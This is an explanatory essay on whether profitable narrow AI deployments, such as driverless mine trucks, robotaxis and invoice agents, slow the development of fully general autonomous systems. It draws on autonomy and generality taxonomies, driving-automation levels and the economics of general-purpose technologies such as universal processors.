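# Do profitable narrow deployments slow the push toward fully general autonomous systems?

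## The question and the terms it needs

At Barrick's Nevada Gold Mines, a haul truck that can carry 290 tonnes of rock operates without a driver, but it may do so only inside the mine. The trade publication MQWorld reported its arrival, and the manufacturer, Komatsu, counted more than 500 driverless trucks of the same model on its customers' sites in April 2026. Other companies sell nearly the opposite, a model that uses a computer much as an office worker does and attempts whatever job the customer types in. It can click through programs, search the web, write documents and run code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses such a model as its running example and names OpenAI's Operator among the early products.

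The truck is a narrow deployment, meaning a system that its operator allows to act on its own only within stated tasks, places or conditions. The office model comes closer to a general system, which can take on new kinds of tasks or settings without anyone rebuilding it for each. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a further step, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it.

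Does making money from narrow deployments slow the push toward general systems that need no supervision? There are arguments both ways. A truck maker with a full order book has little reason to teach its trucks city driving, but the income from those orders pays for engineers, sensors and software that somebody may later use more widely.

### Breadth and independence

"Fully general" often covers both breadth, meaning the range of tasks and settings a system can handle, and independence, meaning how far it can work without a person directing or checking it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate each property on its own scale from 0 to 5. On the generality scale, a system at G.1 has mastered one task but cannot transfer that skill even to neighbouring tasks, one at G.2 handles a family of closely related tasks, one at G.3 works across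 domains that call for different mental abilities, and one at G.5 can do every mental task people do. On the autonomy scale, a system at A.2 needs a person ready to take control at any time, one at A.3 does most things alone but relies on human input for critical decisions, and one at A.4 handles everything itself in certain circumstances. Only a system at A.5 works without any oversight.

| System | Breadth | Independence |
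|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program | G.1 | A.3 |
| Driverless mine truck | G.1 | A.4 |
| Waymo robotaxi | G.2 | A.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | G.3 | A.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | G.3 | A.3 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned four of these ratings, and the truck's rating is based on their definitions. The ratings date from April 2025, and newer models have long since replaced both language models, but the table still shows that the machines needing the least human help were narrow ones.

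Researchers disagree on whether AGI requires autonomy as well as generality. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, grade progress by breadth and quality of performance, and treat autonomy as a matter of how people deploy the system. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* (2025), defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A model that could do any intellectual job but had to ask permission at each step might therefore count as AGI under the first definition but not the second. If firms learn from profitable products to keep a person in the loop, that habit delays AGI as Aguirre defines it but may not delay AGI as Morris and colleagues define it.

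Breadth is ambiguous too. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the ability to perform many tasks fixed in advance and the capacity to learn any task. A firm that builds a hundred separate narrow systems covers many tasks without having a general system. Breadth also comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize Morris and colleagues for offering only two categories, "narrow" and "general", and the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats the criticism. Two categories would indeed hide most of what a firm does when it gradually widens a product.

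### Operational design domains and driving levels

Car engineers have the most developed vocabulary for limits of this kind, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, such as roads, places, speeds, weather and hours. One of the standard's examples is a driverless truck that collects parts at a sea port and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on prescribed roads.

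The SAE levels, by contrast, describe how driving is divided between the person and the system. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both while the driver supervises. From Level 3 upward the system does all the driving while it is on, though at Level 3 someone must be ready to take over when asked. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready, because the system can bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself if something fails or if it nears the edge of its domain. Level 5 removes the domain limit, so the system can drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled human could.

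A full description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 needs both the level and the domain. SAE International acknowledges that the two are independent in principle and that its single scale merges them for simplicity. The merged scale misleads people who read the level as a measure of progress. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. A robotaxi firm could grow from one suburb to a whole continent and stay at Level 4, so the domain shows whether a firm has widened its product.

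SAE International notes that a manufacturer may limit a system's domain for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, as well as technical ones. A narrow domain therefore doesn't show whether the technology could operate more widely. The standard's scale applies only to roads open to the public, so it excludes a truck in a closed mine, even though the truck resembles Level 4 in having no driver to fall back on. A Level 5 car would be general compared with other cars, but it would still be a narrow AI system because it could only drive.

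### Narrow work on a general model

Permissions, rather than capability, often limit how independently software operates. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil sorts its AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools, with limited human direction. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, which sets an upper limit on its permissions. They then decide how much it may do, based on the possible damage, whether anyone can undo its actions, and who answers for mistakes. The company rated one data-engineering agent as highly capable but deliberately gave it less freedom than that rating allowed. Zheng and colleagues expect most working agents to stay in the lower three of their five permission levels. People still supervise agents at the highest level.

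Permission has two parts. Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's reach, which depends on the tools it has, from its autonomy, which depends on how often it must involve the user. In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has little reach but much autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction for regulated industries, with one scale for who reviews and approves the work and another for operational reach. These scales roughly correspond to the level and the domain used for cars.

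A company can use a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for many uses, only to process invoices. Engineers need new maps, new tests and perhaps new sensors to widen a mine truck's domain, but an administrator may need only to grant the invoice agent access to another system, since the underlying model may already be able to do the other work. The customer's caution is also weak evidence of what the model's developer will do, because the developer collects a fee and may spend it on a broader successor.

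### What counts as profitable

"Profitable" also needs defining, because it can describe a unit or a company. Unit profit is what one vehicle, robot or task earns above its own running cost. Company profit also subtracts spending on research, expansion and overheads. Suppose a robotaxi firm has 2,000 cars, and each brings in $300 a day and costs $200 a day to run, for 350 days a year. The unit profit is $35,000 a year per car, or $70 million across the fleet. If the firm spends $1 billion a year on research and overheads, it loses $930 million a year even though each car is profitable.

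Suppose that the city has room for 5,000 such cars. A full fleet would earn $175 million, but the firm would need about 28,600 cars to break even, so it would have to expand to other cities. Or it could cut its other spending to $100 million, fill the one city, and clear $75 million a year. With the same profit per car, one firm has a reason to stay in one city, while another with higher spending or more ambitious investors has a reason to widen its domain as fast as it can.

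### Does the firm stop, does the field slow, does risk fall?

The question in the title is really three questions, and a yes to one does not carry over to the next.

Whether the firm stops widening its domain is the easiest to observe, but people misread it. A firm may stay narrow because its product is profitable, or because the money ran out, a regulator refused a permit or the technology failed elsewhere. Only the first reason supports the idea that profit makes firms content to stay narrow. One has to establish separately whether the narrow product made a profit, at which of the two levels, and whether the firm widened its domain afterwards.

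If a firm stopped working toward a general system, the field might not slow, since a rival may pursue that system instead, perhaps with engineers who left the first firm in frustration. The reward for continuing may be large if AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across industries and prompts further inventions in them. It is just as possible for a firm to slow the field without ever stopping. If it spent twenty years expanding its robotaxi service city by city, it could employ people who would otherwise have worked on something broader.

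Slowing the field would not guarantee less risk either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect generality with harms that spread across sectors, which is a reason to expect some benefit from narrower systems. But they also rate a system's power to change its surroundings, and the narrow Waymo car scores higher on that measure than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools because it is a heavy object moving among people. Aguirre argues that governments can manage the risks of bounded tools, and that the grave danger lies in combining autonomy, breadth and superhuman ability. On that view, narrow products reduce the danger if they replace systems that combine all three, but increase it if their profits fund such systems. The value of any delay depends on how people use the added time. When someone builds AGI is also a separate question from how fast it spreads through the economy, and some researchers expect that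 spread to be slow.

### How narrow success could act on general research

Profitable narrow deployments could affect the push toward fully general autonomous systems through seven channels. Three would slow it: diversion, satisfied demand and commitment to one design. Four would speed it up: reinvestment, data, proof of demand and reusable parts. The channels are easiest to judge when grouped by whether they work through money, customers or technology.

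Diversion means that money, computing power or staff move from general research to narrow products. Reinvestment means that income from narrow products, or capital that the income attracts, goes into more general systems. Rising spending on narrow products is not evidence of diversion, because customers may be supplying money that would never have gone to general research. Better evidence would be a research team reassigned to product work, or a general project that lost its computing budget in the same year, with no other laboratory taking up the work. Evidence of reinvestment would be accounts showing that product income pays for broader research, or investors who cite a narrow product's results as their reason for backing a broader one. The invented robotaxi firm has no company profit to reinvest, but it might raise billions on the strength of its unit profit. A company can do both in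 the same year, so the amount of each matters more than whether it occurs.

Customers can also either slow or speed the push toward generality. They slow it when demand is satisfied, meaning that buyers have what they need and will not pay for more. The test is whether they turn down a broader version that works and is reasonably priced. If nobody has built one, its absence from the market shows nothing about what buyers want. Aguirre gives a reason to doubt that demand will run out, since he sees companies competing for a share of the roughly $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year. Customers speed the push through proof of demand, when investors and rivals see a narrow product's sales and conclude that people will pay for automation. New entrants with broader aims would count as evidence of this, provided that they arrived after the first product became profitable and that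 their backers cited it.

On the technical side, a firm may commit itself to a design that suits its domain, such as hand-written rules or a detailed map of every street, and find it too costly to abandon once its suppliers and staff are organized around it. A whole field can also commit itself to a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the phrase "goal lottery" for cases in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal that its merits do not justify. They apply the phrase mainly to AGI, and commercial pressure can lock in that general goal as easily as a narrow one. Evidence of commitment would be a firm that had to discard the core of its system to leave its domain, or funders who rejected a rival approach while the profitable one dominated the market.

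Narrow deployments could speed general work through two technical channels, data and reusable parts. A system in daily use produces records that developers can use to train a broader one, but volume alone is weak evidence of a benefit, because a model trained on ten million trips around one mine may learn nothing about a city street. The evidence needed is a measured improvement outside the original domain after training on data from inside it. For parts such as sensors, chips, simulators and software tools, one can check whether a later, broader system uses the same component and whether reusing it saved the builders time or money.

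## When one general system pays better than many specialised ones

A general system, like a reusable part, saves money only if it has enough uses. In a hypothetical case, each use needs its own specialised system at $30 million, while a general system costs $400 million to build plus $5 million to adapt to each use. The two options cost the same at 16 uses. With ten uses, a company would pay $300 million for specialised systems or $450 million for a general one. With forty, it would pay $1.2 billion for specialised systems or $600 million for a general one.

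If a general system costs $400 million and each specialised system costs $30 million, the general system pays better once it has more than 16 uses. Each use saves the $30 million price of a specialised system, less a last-mile cost of $5 million, so the threshold is 400 / (30 − 5) = 16. The threshold rises steeply as the last-mile cost approaches the price of a specialised system.

| Last-mile cost per use | Fewest uses at which the general system is cheaper |
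|---|---|
| $0 | 14 |
| $5 million | 17 |
| $15 million | 27 |
| $25 million | 81 |
| $30 million or more | Never |

A worse fit has the same effect as a higher last-mile cost. If the general system did each job slightly worse, making each use worth $3 million less to the company, the saving per use would fall from $25 million to $22 million and the threshold would rise to 19 uses.

Past success also raises the threshold. Suppose the company has already built ten specialised systems that work. It has already spent that money, so it gains nothing by replacing them, and a general system has to pay for itself on new uses alone. The company needs more than 16 further uses, or more than 26 in total, compared with more than 16 for a company starting from nothing. Even ambitious managers may therefore find it cheaper to build an eleventh specialised system.

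Whether a general system is worth building also depends on who owns the uses. A supplier can profit from building one even when none of its customers would gain by building their own. Four companies with five uses each would not build general systems separately, because each would spend $425 million instead of $150 million on specialised systems. Serving all twenty uses, however, would cost $600 million with specialised systems and $500 million with a single general one. An outside supplier could build that system, charge each company $140 million, fitting included, and make $60 million.

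### What it costs to fit a system to a task

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated these costs for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Members of the team describe the method in a Brookings summary, *The last mile problem in AI*. The researchers went through the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks that make up each occupation and picked out 414 that a vision system could take over. They asked people who do those tasks how accurate a system would have to be. They then used scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy to the data and computing power used to build it, to estimate the cost of a system that accurate, and compared it with the wages employers pay for the same work.

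"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking the quality of ingredients takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than such a system costs. An industrial bakery might save enough to cover the cost. The minimum viable scale, the size at which the system costs the same as the labour it replaces, is somewhere between the two.

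Most American employers are too small to profit from automating most of their vision tasks. Only 23% of the pay for vision tasks went to work that a firm could automate at a profit. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, and even a firm with more than a million could not profitably automate the last 15%. If one supplier served a whole industry at competitive prices, work accounting for up to 88% of the pay would be worth automating.

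That jump is a strong argument for sharing costs but a weaker one for generality. One of the shared products that Brookings mentions is a tool that only classifies diamonds, but it can serve many companies. A supplier with enough identical customers can cover its costs with a narrow product. A general product pays when customers differ and each kind is too rare to support its own product.

Falling costs will not quickly close the gap either. Svanberg and colleagues found that costs must fall exponentially for the share of work worth automating to rise linearly. Neil Thompson, a co-author, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that even if costs fell by 20% a year, it would take decades for automating vision tasks to become economical for firms. At that rate, a system that costs $1 million today would cost about $107,000 in ten years, still too much for the small bakery.

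These estimates use wages from 2022 and assume that engineers train a vision model further for each task. They count the wages a firm saves but not anything it might earn from better or faster work. A model that can take on a new visual task from a written instruction would avoid much of the training cost, though someone would still have to connect it to the bakery's equipment and check its results. Brookings argues that ready-made foundation models have not removed the need for customization. Where they do reduce it, the case for generality improves. In the table above, a fall in last-mile cost from $25 million to $5 million cuts the threshold from 81 uses to 17.

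### Many small uses or a few large ones

*General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gave economists their standard account of general-purpose technologies, which have thousands of uses. Such a technology spreads across industries, keeps improving, and makes its users' own research more productive. The paper calls this last property innovational complementarity. Its clearest case is the electric motor, which supplied less than 5% of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80% by 1930. Electric motors provided cheaper power and also changed how factories were laid out. A steam engine drove machinery through belts and shafts, so factory owners had to group their machines around it. Once each machine had its own motor, they could arrange the floor to suit the work.

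A general part can replace specialised ones even when it fits each use badly. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg quote an electronics textbook on why digital circuits replaced the gears in clocks. A chain of identical circuits is a wasteful way to count seconds, but factories make so many of these circuits that they still cost less than purpose-made gears.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg nevertheless expect markets to produce such technologies too slowly, because the people who pay for an improvement collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a better motor would cost $100 million to develop and would bring ten industries $20 million each. If the motor company can collect only 40% of that $200 million, it would receive $80 million, which is less than the development cost, so it doesn't develop the motor. Its customers face the same problem. When a manufacturer redesigns its factory around motors, it adds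 to the demand that funds better ones, and other manufacturers benefit without paying for the redesign. A field can therefore move slowly toward a general technology even if none of its firms has become content with a narrow one.

Having more uses for a technology favours one general system, but heavier use in each case favours specialised ones. Bresnahan and Gambardella (1998) explained why in *The division of inventive labor and the extent of the market*, and Arora and Gambardella set out the model in *The Market for Technology*. In the model, several non-competing firms each need a technology. A firm can develop its own for a fixed cost, or buy a general version from a supplier and adapt it. The cost of adapting rises with how heavily the firm uses the technology, so heavy users develop their own and light users buy the general version.

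A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Twenty firms each use ten units of a technology. Each could develop its own dedicated version for $30 million, or adapt a general one for $1 million per unit. Adapting would cost each firm $10 million, so each would pay the supplier of the general technology up to $20 million. The supplier could collect $400 million in total, exactly what it must spend to create the technology. If total use doubled because twenty more such firms arrived, the supplier could collect up to $800 million. If it doubled because the original firms each used twice as much, adapting would cost each firm $20 million and each would pay at most $10 million. The supplier could then collect only $200 million, half of what it needs to break even.

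Evidence from chemical plants supports the model. In *Is the division of labor limited by the extent of the market?*, Arora, Vogt and Yoon (2009) studied the specialist engineering firms that design plants for chemical companies. Arora and Gambardella report that the number of these suppliers rose when a market gained buyers, but not when the average buyer grew. Investment by large companies also crowded out investment by small ones, which left the suppliers with fewer customers. In 38 developing countries, more suppliers led to more plants in total, because companies without their own engineers could enter the industry.

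On this reasoning, a few mining companies that each run hundreds of similar trucks are poor customers for a general driving system, while thousands of offices with slightly different paperwork are good customers for a general office model. The prediction depends on the number and size of buyers, so it would apply even if mining companies wanted automation as much as offices do.

A supplier's existing business and its mix of potential buyers also affect whether it develops a general product. *Specializing in Generality* (Conti, Gambardella and Novelli, 2019) studied American laser companies from 1993 to 2001. Some sold lasers as components, and others built them into finished products such as medical equipment. During those years, many states passed laser safety rules that made finished products costlier to produce, which gave companies a reason to sell components instead. The study compared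 companies in those states with companies elsewhere. Companies were more likely to respond to the rules by developing lasers with many applications and selling them to other manufacturers if they had no existing business in finished products, or if their potential buyers were spread evenly over many markets.

A company that owns factories, dealers and service crews in one market can use a general technology to enter related markets itself, but each new market needs more factories and dealers. A company that owns only the technology avoids that expense by selling to companies that already have them. Conti and colleagues cite Echelon, which developed a control system for elevators, cars, factories and utilities but stayed out of those businesses. Such firms have the most to gain from a general technology, and they are often not the firms that made the first profitable narrow product.

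### Why narrow inventions often come first

The sums so far assume that somebody can count the uses in advance. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, asks what happens when nobody can. An inventor is considering invention A, which costs r to develop and returns V(A) if the inventor sells it by itself. Another invention, B, would work well with it, and the pair would create an extra value, V(A,B), of which A's inventor would collect a share λ. The inventor may not know that B is possible, however. Bresnahan uses k for the inventor's estimate of the chance of finding a B that fits. The expected payoff from inventing A is then:

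V(A) − r + λ × V(A,B) × k

Suppose A costs $100 million and returns $80 million by itself, and that A and B together would create another $100 million, of which A's inventor would get half. The inventor's expected payoff in millions is −20 + 50k, so the inventor goes ahead only if k is above 0.4. An inventor who puts k at 0.2 expects to lose $10 million, and raising the inventor's share to 80% still leaves an expected loss of $4 million. If B is already on sale, though, the inventor can examine it and talk to its customers. If this raises k to 0.9, the expected gain with the original half share is $25 million.

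Somebody therefore has to invent B without counting on A, so B has to be profitable by itself. Narrow, profitable products meet this condition. If neither invention is profitable alone and k is close to zero, nobody makes either, even though the two together would be profitable. Bresnahan adds that stronger patents are a poor remedy for ignorance, because they give the first inventor a larger share of returns that inventor cannot foresee, at the expense of later inventors who know more.

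Bresnahan then extends the model to a general technology with several applications. Sometimes the general technology comes first, which requires a supplier who already understands its future customers. Often the specific inventions come first, and someone later notices what they have in common. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called this technological convergence. Arora and Gambardella retell his example of nineteenth-century machine-tool makers, who learned to cut and shape metal for gun manufacturers and later sold much the same machines to bicycle manufacturers. Bresnahan adds the "inversion", in which a less valuable use pays for the general technology and the most valuable use comes last.

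The computer followed that path. Scientists and engineers built the early machines in the 1930s and 1940s, often with military money, for calculations such as artillery tables and the design of the hydrogen bomb. They knew what they wanted to calculate, so k was high for them. Office work was a far more valuable use, but few people could see how a calculating machine would do it. IBM was already selling data-processing equipment to businesses in the 1930s, and it spent its research money overwhelmingly on mechanical and electromechanical machines. It turned the computer into a business machine only after about 1951, once others had shown what computers could do.

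IBM's established business kept its research on narrower equipment, at least for a time. Work on general machines went ahead elsewhere because governments paid for it, and IBM later put the result to its most valuable use. Bresnahan blames the delay on missing knowledge rather than contentment, but the two are hard to tell apart from outside because in either case a firm keeps improving what it already sells.

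*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* describes a similar sequence with tractors. They first suited only a few kinds of farm work, and farmers who did that work adopted them quickly. They spread to nearly all crops and field operations only after manufacturers made them more general. Fast sales for the first few uses were a poor guide to how soon tractors would be useful across farming.

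Early narrow versions can also discourage suppliers from building a general one. Bresnahan considers industries that each build a cheaper compromise for themselves before anyone offers a general technology. A supplier can learn from their experience what to build, but if the industries hold strong patents on their compromises, the supplier's share of the gains may be too small to justify building the general technology.

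Developers learn less from narrow products when they already know more about demand for a general one. The developer of an office model that attempts any request has a high k from the start, since it expects wide demand and can read what its customers ask for. It learns less from the success of an invoice-processing firm than IBM learned from the scientists. Developers can probably learn more from narrow products in physical work, where few people can say in advance which farms, warehouses or building sites would buy a broader machine.

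### Leaders, followers and the division of the gains

Competition also affects which firms choose general research. Shi (2026), in *Knowledge Generality, Competition and Growth*, models industries in which a leading firm and a follower each divide their research between general and firm-specific work. General research helps a firm absorb ideas from other industries, but its rival can also learn from it. The leader has more to lose from this, so it favours firm-specific work, while the follower favours general work to catch up.

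Shi tested this on the patents of American listed companies from 1980 to 2018. A patent's generality score is one minus the sum of the squared shares of its citations that come from each technical field, so a patent cited from only one field scores zero. An Oracle patent on software that uses a person's location drew 63 citations from ten fields and scored 0.83, while an IBM patent on clearing a type of computer memory drew ten citations from two fields and scored 0.18. Leaders' patents were less general than followers', as the model predicts. The difference was greatest where the leader was moderately ahead, since a follower that is far behind has little hope of overtaking the leader and so poses little threat.

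State laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival, provide a further test. Where states enforced these agreements more strictly, leaders produced more general patents and followers produced less general ones. Leaders' narrowness therefore comes partly from fear that departing staff will help competitors. This motive differs from satisfaction with a profitable product, although it is also strongest in firms that have something to protect.

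Shi also finds that when broad ideas become harder to find, firms move to firm-specific work because it pays better. In the model, a fall in the productivity of general research explains about half of the slowdown in American growth between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. An industry full of narrow products may therefore be a result of slow general progress as well as a possible cause of it.

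Patent scores are only a loose guide to the generality of AI systems. Engineers in ten fields might cite a patent on a mine truck's sensor even if the truck is used only in mines. The results are much better evidence of how widely other firms can reuse a firm's discoveries, which matters for the field, than of whether the firm widens its own product.

A general developer can also build a foundation model that a specialist adapts to a field such as law or medicine. *Fine-Tuning Games*, by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, models this as a bargain in which the two sides agree on how to split the revenue, and then each decides how much to invest. For a wide range of costs, some split makes both willing to invest, even when one faces much higher costs than the other. With several specialists, some invest in adapting the model, some use it without improving it, and some stay away.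 Wherever the developer receives a share of the revenue, the specialist's narrow product helps to pay for the general model. That share depends on bargaining, so it may be large or small even when the specialist is profitable.

### The last tenth of the work

Another argument for going beyond narrow systems is that the work they leave to people limits how much each worker can produce. Suppose machines take over 90% of the work in making a product and people still do the other 10%. If every unit needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, each worker can contribute to at most ten times as many units as before, however fast the machines run. The limit is one divided by the human share, so it rises to twentyfold if people do 5% of the work and a hundredfold if they do 1%.

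Automation raises output per worker more as the human share of the work shrinks. Automating the first 5% of the work raises output per worker by about 5%, while automating another 5% when humans do only 10% of the work doubles it. By this argument, a company that has automated most of a process has more reason to finish than it had to start, and competition will push firms from partial to full automation.

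William Baumol observed in the 1960s that costs rise in activities where productivity stands still while the rest of the economy advances. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later applied this idea to AI. In their model, essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth even when machines do everything else extremely well. Supporters of full automation take the same result to mean that removing the remaining human step becomes more valuable as machines become able to do more.

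The bottleneck argument depends on being able to sell the extra output. If a company has 100 employees who cost $100,000 each a year and can't sell more than it already makes, automating the first 5% of the work saves five salaries, or $500,000 a year. Cutting the human share from 10% to 5% saves the same amount, though that work is probably harder to automate. If the company could instead keep its 100 employees and sell twenty times its original output, the later cut would be worth far more. The argument is therefore strongest for work with almost unlimited demand, such as software or research, and weak for a mine that can dig only so much ore in a year.

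The case for one general system also depends on the tasks being tied together. Many are separable, so a customer can buy automation for one without the rest. A driverless truck saves the cost of a driver even if people still do all the surveying and blasting. The diamond tool is worth buying even though people still cut and sell the stones. In the small bakery, a machine that checked the flour would save $14,000 whether or not anyone automated the kneading. Automating each of these tasks is worth roughly what people charge to do it, and automating one does not multiply the value of automating the next.

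Svanberg and colleagues value tasks separately, and even the largest firms in their analysis found the last 15% of vision work too expensive to automate. That result would weaken if the remaining tasks held up everything else, because automating them would then be worth more to a firm than the wages it saved. Whether a human step is a bottleneck depends on the business, and a simple check is whether machines stand idle waiting for people.

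### The case for stopping

The arguments above show that breadth can pay, but a company with a profitable narrow system has good reasons to leave it narrow.

Testing costs can rise quickly because each new type of condition multiplies the number of combinations to test. A vehicle that meets four kinds of surface, five kinds of weather and three levels of traffic faces 60 combinations. Adding ten kinds of road user makes 600. At a hypothetical $100,000 per combination, that raises the testing bill from $6 million to $60 million. A more general system may need less testing if good performance in one setting reliably carries over to others, but the company has to convince a regulator or insurer that it does, which may require many of the same tests.

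An accident in the new setting can also damage the old business, so the more a firm earns from a narrow product, the more reason it has not to widen it. Suppose a narrow product earns $50 million a year, and widening it would bring a one-time gain of $10 million but carry a 5% chance of an accident that shuts everything down for four years. The expected loss is 5% of $200 million, or $10 million, which cancels the gain before the company has paid for testing or compensated any victims. A start-up entering the same market with no established product would run the same risk of an accident without putting $50 million a year at stake.

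The company also has to weigh a general system against other uses of the money. In the opening example, the $400 million for a general system would pay for thirteen specialised ones. If each earned $6 million a year from the start, together they would bring in $78 million a year. If the general system took five years to develop, choosing it would mean giving up $390 million of income with no guarantee that it would work. A board could reasonably turn it down on those figures, unless it feared that a rival would get there first. The calculation changes when the company runs out of specialised uses worth $6 million a year, so a firm with many easy narrow opportunities should stay narrow longer than one with few.

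Specialised models can also be cheaper to run. Suppose a general model costs $5 million to fit to a job and ten cents per task, while a specialised one costs $30 million to build and one cent per task. The buyer recovers the extra $25 million after about 278 million tasks and saves nine cents on each task after that. Chip designers use a formula of the same form to choose between specialised and universal processors. A bank that handles a billion payments a year would commission the specialised model even though a general one could already do the work, but a law firm with 50,000 documents would not. This matches Bresnahan and Gambardella's prediction that the heaviest users leave the general supplier.

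Losing heavy users could hurt general development, because they have the most to spend. It would hurt less where the specialist depends on the general model. Engineers often train a small specialist model on the answers of a large general one, which is cheaper than starting from scratch. The buyer then runs only the narrow system, but the developer still needs a better general model each time it wants to build a better specialist, and may have to pay for access to one.

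## Computer chips: specialised against universal processors

For more than thirty years, nearly everyone's computer purchases helped pay for the universal processor, a chip that can run any program, but heavy users eventually left it. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) explains why the universal processor succeeded for so long and then lost ground to chips that do a few kinds of calculation very well.

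In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for the electronics of a new calculator. Busicom had in mind a chip that could only work as a calculator. Intel instead designed a universal processor, the 4004 of 1971, and programmed it to behave like one. Other customers could use the same chip by changing the software. Their purchases paid for a better and cheaper chip, which attracted more industries, and those sales paid for the next one. By one estimate, processors became about 400,000 times faster over the following 45 years.

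Home appliances, unlike computers, moved toward specialised parts. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in electric motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. The Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that a family could attach to several hand-driven appliances in turn. If motors had improved as quickly as chips later did, one cheap design might have become strong enough for every appliance. But cheap motors remained weak, so manufacturers fitted each kind of appliance with its own. A blender's motor today is about 350 times as powerful as a hand-held fan's.

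Thompson and Spanuth attribute the difference mainly to the rate of improvement. A buyer who paid millions for a specialised chip in the 1990s could expect universal chips to overtake it within a few years, but the maker of a blender motor faced no such threat.

### When a specialised chip pays

In the model, a buyer can spend the same money on either one specialised chip, which starts out faster but never improves, or a series of universal chips, each better than the last. The specialised chip is the better purchase if it does more work in total over the period the money covers.

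Call the performance of the specialised chip Ps and that of the first universal chip Pu. Universal chips improve by a fraction λ each year, so λ is 0.48 if they improve by 48%. T is the number of years for which the price of one specialised chip would keep the buyer supplied with universal ones. Over those years the specialised chip does Ps × T units of work. Adding up the rising performance of the universal chips gives Pu × ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / ln(1 + λ), where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing both totals by Pu × T gives the rule. The specialised chip pays when:

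Ps / Pu ≥ ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ))

The left side is the speed-up from specialising, and the right side is the average performance of the universal chips over the period, as a multiple of their initial performance.

T depends on prices. Let m be the number of years a buyer keeps each universal chip, κ the cost of making one more chip of either kind, F the fixed cost of developing the specialised chip, and N the number of copies sold. Each specialised chip then costs κ + F/N. Thompson and Spanuth estimate from Intel's accounts that a universal chip's share of fixed costs is about as large as its manufacturing cost, so it costs 2κ. If both kinds carry the same profit margin, the price ratio is (κ + F/N) / 2κ, and multiplying it by m gives:

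T = (m / 2) × (1 + F / (κN))

Suppose a specialised chip costs $30 million to develop and $50 a copy to make, and sells 167,000 copies. Each copy then costs about $230, including about $180 of the development cost, while a universal chip costs $100. The price of one specialised chip therefore buys 2.3 universal chips, which last 9.2 years if each is used for four years. If universal chips improve by 48% a year, as they did from 2000 to 2004, their performance over that period averages about ten times its starting level, so the specialised chip breaks even if it is about ten times as fast as the first universal chip.

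At 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, universal chips would average only 1.5 times their starting performance over the same 9.2 years. At that rate, a tenfold speed-up is far more than the buyer needs, and a specialised chip can break even with far fewer copies.

| Speed-up from specialising | Copies needed at 48% a year | Copies needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
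| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The right-hand column overstates the case for specialised chips. At 27,000 copies, each one costs as much as 46 years' supply of universal chips, and the rule counts 46 years of work from it, which is longer than anyone keeps a chip. With volume fixed at 167,000 copies, the required speed-up falls from ten to 1.5. This is firmer evidence of how much specialised designs benefit from slower progress.

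The first formula can also be applied to AI. Suppose a specialised system initially does twice as much work as a general one and is never improved. If general systems double in performance every year, the two do equal amounts of work over about 1.8 years, so the specialised system is worth buying only if it costs less than 1.8 years' use of the general one. If general systems improve by 8% a year, that period is about 16 years. The same initial advantage therefore justifies a higher price when general systems improve more slowly.

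Firms therefore have more reason to stop at a narrow product when general progress is already slow. As Shi found with patents, causation can run in either direction.

### How a general technology loses its users

Improvement in universal processors slowed before specialised processors became widespread. Until about 2004, shrinking the transistors on a chip let engineers run it faster. Heat and other physical limits then ended most of that gain, and annual improvement on a standard speed test fell from 52% to 22%. Before 2010, only a handful of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers used specialised processors, but by 2018 these were adding more computing power to that list than universal processors were.

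Departing users can then make the slowdown worse, because their purchases would have helped to pay for the next universal chip. That chip arrives later or improves less, so more customers find it worthwhile to leave. Thompson and Spanuth call this a fragmenting cycle, the reverse of the one that began with the 4004.

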